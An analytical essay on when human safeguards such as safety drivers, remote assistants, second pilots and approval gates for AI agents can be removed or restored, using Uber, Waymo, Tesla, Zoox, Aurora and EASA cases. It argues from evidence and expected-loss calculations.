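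On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's driving software, with one operator aboard.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. It never classified her as a pedestrian, but switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to look out for them.

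The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, so that a false alarm would not make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave no signal that it had begun. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision without exceeding Uber's braking limit. The design allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent a crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

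The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before impact. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

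The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one 26.5-second stretch on the same road during an earlier lap. Uber had a camera pointing at her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. In the preceding year, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though it checked recordings infrequently and usually only after someone reported a problem. Uber could have used the recordings to measure how closely its operators were watching, which would have been a good start on estimating their catch rate.

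Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let the company run more cars. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have spotted the hazard. A second person in the car would also have made it much harder for the operator to watch television.

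The Volvo's own emergency braking was off as well. Uber's system disabled it because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstated the system's performance. But in track tests by a British research organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so that both systems could run together. The interference was a real problem, but Uber could have solved it before testing on public roads.

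Uber could justify the one-second delay, the disabled automatic braking and the removal of the second operator by pointing to the remaining operator, but together these decisions made that person almost the only protection. If an operator misses one hazard in five and an independent braking system also misses one in five, both will miss only one in 25. Disabling the braking system raises the missed hazards to one in five, and the operator's record of past takeovers would not show this fivefold increase.

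Uber's record with safety drivers on board would not have raised much alarm before the crash in Tempe. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. I would put more weight on Uber's choices than that ordering suggests, because any company that asks hundreds of people to watch uneventful roads should expect some to stop watching.

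When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

### How Waymo and Tesla emptied the driver's seat

A company can move the operator away from the controls in stages, and each stage makes it harder to stop the errors that need the fastest reaction. A monitor in the passenger seat can still see the road and grab the wheel, but can't easily reach the brake pedal. A monitor in a following car can watch the robotaxi but needs a data link to control it. Remote staff see only what the car's sensors send them.

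Waymo's driverless operation around Phoenix started small, and its published record up to September 2020 covered just 65,000 miles. By September 2026, Waymo offered driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

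Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and Waymo's next update reported more than 270 million by the end of June, an increase of about 50 million in three months. At the same rate per car, a fleet five times as large would drive about 250 million miles a quarter, nearly as much as the whole record to June. A fault that causes trouble once in 100 million miles might have appeared two or three times so far, but with the larger fleet it would appear two or three times every quarter.

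Tesla's withdrawal of safety monitors has involved more stages, and outsiders have had to work out much of the sequence themselves. When the Austin service began in June 2025, the monitor sat in the passenger seat, according to the trade publication ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. On 22 January 2026, chief executive Elon Musk announced the first rides without a monitor in the car. Musk had repeatedly promised such rides by the end of 2025, TTNews reported, and Tesla's shares rose as much as 4% after the announcement. Only "a few" cars were operating without monitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

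Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026) reports that Teslas with monitors inside were following the unmonitored cars seen that day. Two days later, an ice storm in Austin interrupted the service. An enthusiast who had travelled there to find an unmonitored car took 42 rides, and every one had a monitor. In the last five, the monitor was in the driver's seat.

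Electrek, which is highly critical of Tesla, concluded that the company had scaled back or paused the unmonitored rides. The 42 monitored rides are weak evidence of a complete pause. By the rule of three, up to about 7% of rides could still have had no monitor, which is consistent with "a few" cars. Five consecutive rides with the monitor back in the driver's seat are more suggestive. Tesla may have become more cautious, perhaps because of the weather, but it doesn't appear to have explained the change.

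By August, Tesla had apparently removed the monitors from its whole Austin service. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reports that the crowdsourced Robotaxi Tracker logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, none with a monitor. If those rides were typical, at most about 2% of rides still had one. But the tracker relies mainly on riders who log their own trips, and its creator had interned on Tesla's robotaxi team that summer. Other riders' posts support the finding, but Tesla publishes no comparable data.

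The change was also less sudden than it looked. The tracker had listed only 28 active unmonitored cars across six markets a week earlier, but part of the increase since then came from its creator finding better sources.

When Tesla launched the Cybercab in September, it announced that its fleet had passed one million unmonitored miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). More than half of those miles were therefore driven in about six weeks of late summer, so they provide little evidence about winter roads.

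### Advice, remote driving and delay

Remote staff at most robotaxi companies give advice while the software controls the steering and brakes. They might confirm that a lane is closed or approve a route around an obstacle. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can also drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph.

Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about four feet at 10 mph and 20 feet at 45 mph. Companies reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad, while May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. These figures cover only one direction, so sending information to an assistant and receiving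 a reply takes longer.

Differences in delay between companies probably matter little when an assistant is advising a stationary car, although the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats them as a serious risk. Koopman suggests that an assistant may need 45 seconds to understand a confusing scene, and an extra tenth of a second hardly changes that. The extra delay does matter if the car is moving or someone is steering it remotely. Tesla allows remote steering but did not give the senator an average or worst-case delay.

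If the connection fails or becomes too slow, cars from several companies are supposed to reach a safe state by themselves, typically by pulling over. But a car that needed help because it couldn't find a way through roadworks may also struggle to find a safe place to stop.

The number of cars per remote assistant is hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars request help. Waymo has about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. If each car sends one request every two hours and each request takes a minute, an assistant is busy for about 22 minutes an hour. At four times that rate, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. The companies keep the rate secret, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them is to that point.

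Requests can also arrive together. Koopman warns that a power cut or an earthquake could leave dozens or hundreds of cars blocking roads, including the routes emergency services need. If 300 cars requested help at once and 70 assistants each took two minutes per request, the last cars would wait eight minutes before anyone looked at them. Average staffing figures don't show this problem, so a company should test its remote service under a simulated surge before it expands the fleet.

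Publishing how often cars ask for help would make the companies easier to judge, but it could also push them to reduce requests, which Koopman points out can make a car less likely to ask when it should. Companies could also publish waiting times and the incidents in which a car should have asked but didn't. A fall in requests would then count as an improvement only if missed requests weren't rising.

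### Whether a remote assistant is still a driver

Robotaxi companies say that remote assistants only help and that the software remains responsible for driving safely. All seven companies told Senator Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

Two Waymo incidents show that this protection can fail. Koopman reports that a remote assistant in San Francisco told a car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously injured. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information.

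A car asks for remote help because its software can't settle a question confidently, so the software can't reliably check the answer either, at least when the question is the colour of a traffic light. It may be able to reject advice that would steer the car into a visible wall, but the companies' assurance covers much more than that.

Koopman argues that anyone whose input can directly cause a crash is doing some of the driving, whatever the company calls the job. On this view, companies still use human drivers, who now work remotely and do less of the driving. This is a fair way to think about responsibility, because a person who sends a car through a red light is directly involved in what the car does.

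Calling a remote assistant a "driver" overstates the safeguard, because an assistant usually learns of a hazard only if the software requests help. The assistant can also introduce new errors. Replacing a safety driver with a remote assistant therefore lowers the share of sudden hazards caught and adds some harm from mistaken interventions, even though both arrangements involve a person.

Assistants also need to know the traffic rules where the cars drive. About half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad and need a driving licence from the country where they work, but not an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this an unacceptable risk and asks whether the assistant in the school bus case had an American licence. The answer would matter because school bus rules differ between countries, but a licence is only a rough sign of competence. Testing assistants on difficult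 situations in the areas where the cars drive would be more informative.

Remote driving has caused crashes even with a safety monitor in the car. In July 2025, a Tesla in Austin wouldn't move forward, so its monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both cars had a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

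Electrek (2026) later found a third case, in Houston, in Tesla's reports to the federal road-safety regulator. The report on it was the first of 22 to list a remote driver. The 10 mph limit probably helped keep the damage small in the two Austin crashes. But those crashes also suggest that two human safeguards can interfere with each other, since a monitor who has just handed the car to a colleague may assume the colleague can see the fence.

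### Crashes after the safety drivers left

Waymo has by far the larger public record of driving without anyone at the wheel. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

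The first figure corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. A 95% confidence interval for a count of 185 is about 159 to 214, so the true reduction would be between about 79% and 84% if the human benchmark were exact. The benchmark is itself an estimate, so the real uncertainty is greater, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

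The result for serious crashes is based on far fewer events. Waymo gives a rate of about 0.01 per million miles, which means only a handful over the whole distance. If there were three, compared with 60 expected from human drivers, the 95% interval for that count would run from about 0.6 to 8.8. The reduction could then be from about 85% to 99%, which would still be a large improvement. But the category combines deaths with serious injuries, so we can't tell from it whether the cars reduce deaths by the same amount.

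An earlier comparison, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found that the driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The intersection result is especially relevant to removing safety drivers because collisions in crossing traffic were the kind that Waymo's Phoenix operators had mostly prevented, and so the kind most likely to increase after the operators left.

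This is much better evidence than a supervised record, because no safety driver was there to hide the software's errors, but it is still evidence about the software and remote staff together. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The latest comparison covers five areas, while the service operates in 14 cities, so the result may not apply equally to the newer cities.

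Tesla's record is much harder to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted 14 crashes in the company's federal reports. Electrek calculated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 paid miles. Grzelewski reported that this was nearly four times the rate for human drivers (*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, 2026).

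That comparison is shaky. Several of the reported crashes involved another road user hitting a stationary Tesla, and people often don't report minor contacts like that. Monitors were also aboard for most of the driving, so the figure describes the supervised service. The software alone would have done worse if the monitors were preventing crashes, but it might have done better if they or the remote staff were causing some, as in the fence crash.

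For most of the service's first year, outsiders couldn't sort the crashes by cause. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla was the only company to redact every crash description it sent to the regulator. The 17 descriptions it released in May 2026 showed that most of the crashes weren't the software's fault and that remote operators had caused two.

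The descriptions still aren't enough to calculate crash rates before and after Tesla removed the monitors. That requires the number of miles driven with and without a monitor, and whether one was present in each crash. Tesla has announced totals for unmonitored miles, but it doesn't publish regular figures on its fleet or on how often remote staff step in. Its July claim of no "notable" incidents doesn't supply the missing figures. In August, a passenger filmed an unmonitored Tesla driving through a row of plastic posts that had stood there since at least February 2024, and The Next Web notes that nobody outside the company knows whether a remote operator approved the manoeuvre.

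Tesla could learn something useful even from one million miles. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers in its areas have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. If Tesla had none in its first million unmonitored miles, the rule of three would put its rate below about three per million miles, slightly better than the benchmark. The comparison would be rough because the cities differ, and it would provide almost no information about deaths. Tesla would only need to publish the injury count and the matching mileage for others to check the comparison.

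## Who decides that a safeguard can go, and on what evidence

The United States has no federal performance standard for self-driving cars, so developers largely decide for themselves when a car is safe enough to drive alone, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). A company that wants others to trust that decision has to show its reasoning, usually in a safety case. Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, have published a good deal about theirs.

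### What goes into a safety case

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that decides on refund requests and a clerk who approves each decision. To stop requiring approval for refunds under $50, the shop would start its safety case with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "without a clerk, the agent will get at most one refund in 200 wrong". A claim that the agent is "reliable" would be too vague for any result to contradict.

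The safety case then states the operating conditions. These might be refunds under $50, requests in English, the current software version, and any month except December, when scams are most common at the shop. All other refunds still need the clerk's approval.

The evidence for removing the clerk's check has to show how often the agent itself makes mistakes. Thousands of refunds without problems don't show this, because the clerk may have stopped the bad ones. The shop could instead ask experienced staff to judge 600 of the agent's decisions without seeing what the clerk did. If they found no mistakes, the rule of three would put the error rate at no more than 0.5%, with 95% confidence.

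Objections are probably the most useful part of the safety case for an outside reader, and the easiest to leave out. Once fraudsters learn that nobody checks small refunds, they may send hundreds of claims for $49. The 600 test cases date from when a clerk was checking, so they don't show how the agent would handle such an attack. The shop could respond by allowing each customer one unchecked refund a month. If it has no good answer, it should say so in the safety case, because whoever signs accepts that risk.

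The person who signs off on removing a safeguard needs the authority to refuse and enough time to read the argument for removal. Their bonus also shouldn't depend on the launch, which rules out most product managers.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes how Waymo makes this decision. The company applies twelve criteria, in three groups, before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. Its goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows for some residual risk.

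| What Waymo examines | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Whether engineers built and checked the system properly | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| How the cars are likely to drive | Collision avoidance; predicted collision rates; blocking traffic; obeying traffic rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations likely to cause severe injury |
| How the company handles problems | Judging bugs by their worst plausible outcome; managing known risks; monitoring cars in service |

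Several of these cover dangers that a collision count would miss. A robotaxi that stops in a fast lane puts other drivers at risk even if it never hits anything, so Waymo sets target rates for bad stops and for cars that staff have to retrieve. For severe injuries, the company checks how well the software handles a list of dangerous situations and how often new ones turn up. If new ones keep appearing, the list is probably far from complete.

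Waymo tests collision avoidance against a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. This is a harder standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the review begins, which makes it harder to relax the target after a disappointing result. Senior staff then weigh the results together instead of combining them into a score. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release. Weighing the results this way lets staff respond to a worrying pattern that no formula anticipated. But Favaro and colleagues don't give the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how close a release came to failing.

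The decision passes through three levels. Each assessment method has an owner, who proposes its targets and reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves the targets and, later, the release.

The board can also approve less than the developers asked for. It can exclude dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage or allow more of the miles in cities the company knows well. A mileage cap limits the harm if the prediction was wrong. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in the spring of 2026. At that rate, a fault that injured someone every two million miles would cause about 25 injuries in three months. If the board capped the new version at two million miles until it reviewed the results, the fault would probably cause about one.

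All three levels are inside Waymo. A separate team led by certified safety experts writes the company's safety case, partly to reduce confirmation bias. That should help catch honest mistakes, but it does less to counter commercial pressure, because the writers and the board work for the same company. The best outside check comes after release, when anyone can compare Waymo's published crash figures with those of human drivers.

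### Zoox's single risk estimate

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver can't take over. The company tests its software in retrofitted vehicles with human drivers, but its vice president Qi Hommes told Axios that Zoox had to rely more on simulation and analysis than on "just driving a lot of miles". Zoox published its method in August 2026, as it began charging passengers in Las Vegas.

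Zoox (2026) adds up the estimated risks from its driving software, its vehicle hardware and its operations, including mistakes by remote staff. It expresses the total in miles per collision, per injury and per death, but the risks have to be added as events per mile. With invented figures, if software caused an injury every two million miles, and hardware and remote staff each caused one every ten million, the total would be 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7 injuries per million miles, or one every 1.4 million miles.

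Zoox compares the result with federal crash data for human drivers, adjusted for the speeds of the roads its cars use. Before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, the company must confirm that the total still meets its target of being "significantly safer" than human drivers.

Including remote staff in the total is a strength, because a remote assistant can cause a crash as well as prevent one. Zoox can also use the total to judge trade-offs, such as a new sensor that halves the hardware risk but makes the software slightly worse.

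However, the total leaves out any hazard that nobody has thought of. In July 2026, Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis after one entered the scene of a fire in Las Vegas without recognising the thick smoke. The faulty software had been on public roads since 23 April, according to the recall report from the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). If Zoox was already using the approval process it later described, that process missed the fault. Zoox accepts that its main measure can miss rare situations, so it also tests the robotaxi in simulated near-disasters, where it must do at least as well as a normal human driver.

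Before Zoox published its method, safety campaigners complained that its evidence wasn't public. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) reported on 31 July that NHTSA had cleared Zoox to charge for rides, with a limit of 2,500 vehicles over two years. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that there "really was no data behind the promises".

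The August publication addresses only part of that complaint. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox gave neither its target nor its fleet's current result. "Significantly safer" could mean 20% or 90% safer, and outsiders cannot tell whether the cars have reached either level.

Hommes told Axios that three million miles of driving had given Zoox quite high confidence in its predictions. That is plausible for minor collisions, which happen often enough to compare with a forecast, but it can't be true for deaths. Even three million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above about one per million miles, roughly 90 times the human rate.

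NHTSA had recorded 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March, but that number isn't very informative. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, robotaxi companies report many minor incidents that human drivers wouldn't, and most don't report their mileage. Zoox could settle much of the argument by publishing its miles driven and, for each kind of event, the predicted rate and the actual count.

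### California's permits

In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that let companies remove the safety driver only in stages. A manufacturer first tests with a driver, then tests without one, and only then applies to offer a commercial service. Cars need 50,000 miles at each of the two test stages, and heavy trucks need 500,000. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, at least 200,000 of the million truck miles must be in California.

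These stages change one safeguard at a time, as Utah's phases for prescription renewals do. The driverless test stage is especially valuable because it shows how the cars perform alone while the fleet is still small.

The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety, because a car that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still average one every 17,000 miles, about 30 times the reported rate for human drivers. The requirement is better understood as a minimum amount of experience, enough to expose a badly unprepared system. Most of the evidence has to come from the safety case that the rules also require, which covers hardware, software and operations.

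The department can revoke a permit if it finds that a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", a term that Inside Global Tech says the rules don't define. This lets officials act on a danger that nobody foresaw, but it leaves companies and the public without a numerical threshold for judging whether a vehicle is safe enough or a decision is justified. Short of revoking a permit, the department can limit a fleet's size or keep it off the road in bad weather. The rules also require companies to report their mileage, which should make it easier to calculate crash rates in California.

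### Three standards of proof

A car can cause harm even when it behaves as its designers intended. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on describing risk in automated driving, concludes that someone therefore has to define how much risk is acceptable. A regulator could ask whether the system is no worse without the safeguard, whether it is better than an average human, or whether its risk is below a fixed limit.

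These standards can give different answers. The table shows two invented robotaxis, with rates in injury crashes per million miles. The human average of 3.8 is the benchmark implied by Waymo's figures, and the fixed limit is 0.8.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with a safety driver | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Rate without one | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| No worse without the safety driver? | No | Yes |
| Better than the average human? | Yes | No |
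| Below the fixed limit? | No | No |

Car A is far safer than human drivers, but removing its safety driver would still increase injuries per mile by two-thirds. Car B's safety drivers cause slightly more harm than they prevent, so removing them would make the car slightly safer, but it shouldn't be carrying passengers with or without them. Comparing a system with and without its safeguard helps people decide whether to remove the safeguard, but not whether to use the system at all.

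Whether a car is safer than human drivers depends on which drivers it is compared with. An average that includes drunk drivers is easier to beat than the record of a sober taxi driver, who may be the passenger's alternative. A fixed limit on the crash rate avoids that argument, though someone still has to choose the number. A limit per mile also doesn't cap total harm. At Car A's rate, a fleet would cause five injury crashes in five million miles and 250 in 250 million.

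Companies have an incentive to choose a standard they can meet, so the standard should be set before the results are in. For a system like Car A, a regulator might reasonably accept some extra risk per mile if removing the driver brought a large benefit, but the company should then have to show that benefit too.

### One pilot during cruise

European aviation regulators have applied the strictest of these tests, that flying must be as safe without the safeguard as with it. EU rules require two pilots on jet airliners. The second pilot wasn't introduced as a temporary safeguard, but aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone with more automation.

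The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of flying with one pilot at the controls. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how researchers went through the events a crew might face, such as smoke, an engine failure or a sick passenger, and asked what would change in each case. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments.

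*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the first experiment, held in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Nine two-pilot crews each flew two scenarios. In each, the captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot then had to deal with either a passenger's worsening medical condition or the failure of two hydraulic systems. Captains were not allowed to act or join decisions until 15 minutes after they were called back, a delay meant to imitate grogginess after sleep.

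In the medical scenario, four pilots called the captain back after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate diversion. Pilots said they would worry about waking a captain without good reason. After returning, five of the nine captains broke the 15-minute rule, and several pilots called a fixed waiting time unrealistic.

Pilots flying alone made some worrying errors. One chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and found the mistake while briefing the captain. In the hydraulic scenario, another switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because a second warning went off. But a captain in a different crew also overlooked the closure after returning to the cockpit, and no crew flew the scenarios with both pilots present throughout. The experiment therefore can't show that being alone caused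 the mistakes.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the second experiment, which used real sleep. Five crews arrived at an A320 simulator at three in the morning. In three crews, the flying pilot had to wake the other because their destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two, the fire came long after a planned rest had ended. The three woken crews handled the fire about as quickly as the other two, but one of the woken pilots didn't feel fit to act and left the flying pilot to manage alone. Comparing three crews with two could easily miss a large difference.

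These results don't establish that flying with one pilot awake is more dangerous. The final report reached the narrower conclusion that nobody could currently demonstrate equivalent safety. Its main reasons were tasks for which it found no adequate replacement for the second pilot:

- A fellow pilot notices that a colleague has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulation study. Available sensors are less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
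- Two pilots check each other's decisions. A computer can do this for some predictable tasks, but not for all of them.
- A pilot woken in an emergency may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.

The researchers also pointed out that the pilot at the controls would have to stay belted in for up to two and a half hours, though healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average.

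Manufacturers hadn't supplied details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the researchers couldn't judge how well those systems would work. Withholding the evidence counted against the manufacturers. American regulators allowed Zoox to run a limited service while the public still couldn't see the company's results.

EASA now wants the benefits of new cockpit technology to be demonstrated in flights with two pilots first. This is sensible, but a safe record on those flights won't be enough, because the second pilot can correct the technology's failures. A better test would run an incapacitation detector silently and compare its results with the second pilot's judgment. Real incapacitation is rare, so testers would have to stage most of the cases in a simulator. The agency has time for this, since it had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025,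 *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

### The cost of waiting

Demanding more evidence can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars onto American roads once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting led to more deaths in nearly all the futures they modelled, and in some cases to hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

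If a self-driving car is safer than the human driver it replaces, it starts saving lives at once, and each year of delay means more deaths. Self-driving cars may also improve faster once many of them are in use.

The argument depends on someone being able to tell when the cars are 10% safer. Measuring that difference in deaths would take billions of miles of driving, so a car that its developer believes is 10% safer could be 10% more dangerous. Zipper (2026) answers the question in his title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, with "We Don't Know". That seems too pessimistic for injuries, given Waymo's published record, but Tesla and Zoox have no comparable public record.

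The RAND comparison is also between self-driving cars and ordinary human driving. A company deciding whether to remove safety drivers has to consider a third option, which is keeping them, and how much that would limit use of the cars. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over some amount of driving. Over the same amount, robotaxis alone would cause 90, and robotaxis with attentive safety drivers would cause 50. If the cost of safety drivers limits robotaxis to a tenth of the driving, the total is 95 deaths, 5 from robotaxis and 90 from human drivers. Removing the safety drivers and letting robotaxis do all the driving would save five lives.

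If the company could afford safety drivers for half of the driving, there would be 75 deaths, and removing the drivers would lead to 15 more. If it could afford them for only a fifth, the number of deaths would be the same with or without them. Waiting to remove a safeguard therefore does the most harm when the safeguard keeps a good system from reaching most of the people it would help.

By that measure, regulators give up little by refusing to let airline pilots fly alone. Airliners already fly safely with two pilots awake, and Rutten and colleagues expected no significant economic benefit unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours. A robotaxi developer with strong evidence has a better case against delay. But allowing a small driverless fleet first would still save some of the lives and show whether the prediction was right.

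### Gates that should stay

Some researchers think people should keep certain controls no matter how good the evidence becomes. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as they give a system more control. They oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set by people. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported about 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

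One objection is that human control helps only when the human notices the problem. The officers in 1980 had independent information and a strong reason to check. A programmer looking at the fiftieth permission prompt of the day has neither, so permanent prompts on every action would probably protect very little. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is much stronger for the few actions that are rare and would be very harmful if they went wrong.

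A rough calculation can help to decide which approval requirements to keep. Requiring a reviewer's approval prevents an average loss of p × c × L per action, where p is the chance that the proposed action is dangerous, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, and L is the loss if a dangerous action goes ahead. The requirement is worth keeping if the average loss prevented exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time.

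If a file edit has a one in 100 chance of causing $10 of damage and a reviewer catches half of such errors, each review prevents an average loss of five cents. A ten-second review at $60 an hour costs about 17 cents, so the company should drop the approval requirement for these edits.

Now suppose that once a month an agent proposes a change to a company's main database and backups, with a one in 1,000 chance of destroying $5 million worth of data. With the same catch rate, each ten-minute review costs $10 and prevents an average loss of $2,500. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, would still prevent an average loss of $680.

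If the reviewer catches half the errors, review is worthwhile until the agent's error rate falls to one in 250,000. Defenders of autonomy could argue that the agent will improve and that the gate should go when it has, but by the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 750,000 changes without an error, or 62,500 years at one change a month. Testers could run that many trials much faster in a sandbox, but they would have to show that the practice changes were as varied and difficult as the real ones. Until they can show this, the company has no good reason to give up a ten-minute check.

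## Putting a safeguard back

A company can remove a safeguard on good evidence and still be wrong, because it was lucky during testing or conditions changed later. The harm depends on how soon the company notices and how quickly it can put the safeguard back, a step called restoration. Restoration is much easier to plan before the removal. Afterwards, the people who would have to order it are often the ones who argued for the removal, and the budget no longer includes staff for the safeguard.

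### What the plan has to name

Suppose the online shop has stopped asking a clerk to approve refunds under $50. It needs a signal to watch, such as the number of wrong refunds that experienced staff find in a random sample of 350 each week. It also needs a trigger, the result at which the clerk starts approving these refunds again. If the agent gets one refund in 200 wrong, as the shop claimed, the sample will contain fewer than two mistakes on average. Five or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 30, so five is a reasonable trigger.

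The duty manager should have the authority to turn approvals back on without consulting the team that launched the agent. The plan should also limit how long this can take, based on how fast losses could grow. If fraudsters can send 300 claims for $49 in an hour, each hour of delay could cost the shop $14,700. At 3 a.m., when no clerk is available, the shop can hold all refunds until one arrives.

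### Aurora's observers

Aurora launched its commercial driverless trucks in Texas on 27 April 2025 and put a person back in the driver's seat less than three weeks later. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote that the manufacturer Paccar had asked for this because its trucks contained "certain prototype parts". The stated reason was Paccar's concern, not a crash. He wrote that Aurora's safety case, which covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, showed that the truck didn't need the person, but that the company respected the request.

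Aurora could move human observers to the front seat quickly because it had few trucks and already employed them. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* reports that the observers had been riding in the back on trips where bad weather was likely. If the truck pulled over to wait out a storm, the observer could drive it the rest of the way.

Officially, these observers were not safety drivers. Urmson wrote that they would not operate the truck and that the software would still do all the driving, including pulling over if something went wrong. It is unclear, then, how they would help if a prototype part failed. Paccar may have expected an observer to grab the wheel in an emergency despite the policy, or it may have wanted observers for legal or commercial reasons. Paccar declined to comment, and Urmson didn't identify the parts, so outsiders couldn't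 tell what would have to change before the observers could leave. A restoration plan should also state the condition for removing the safeguard again.

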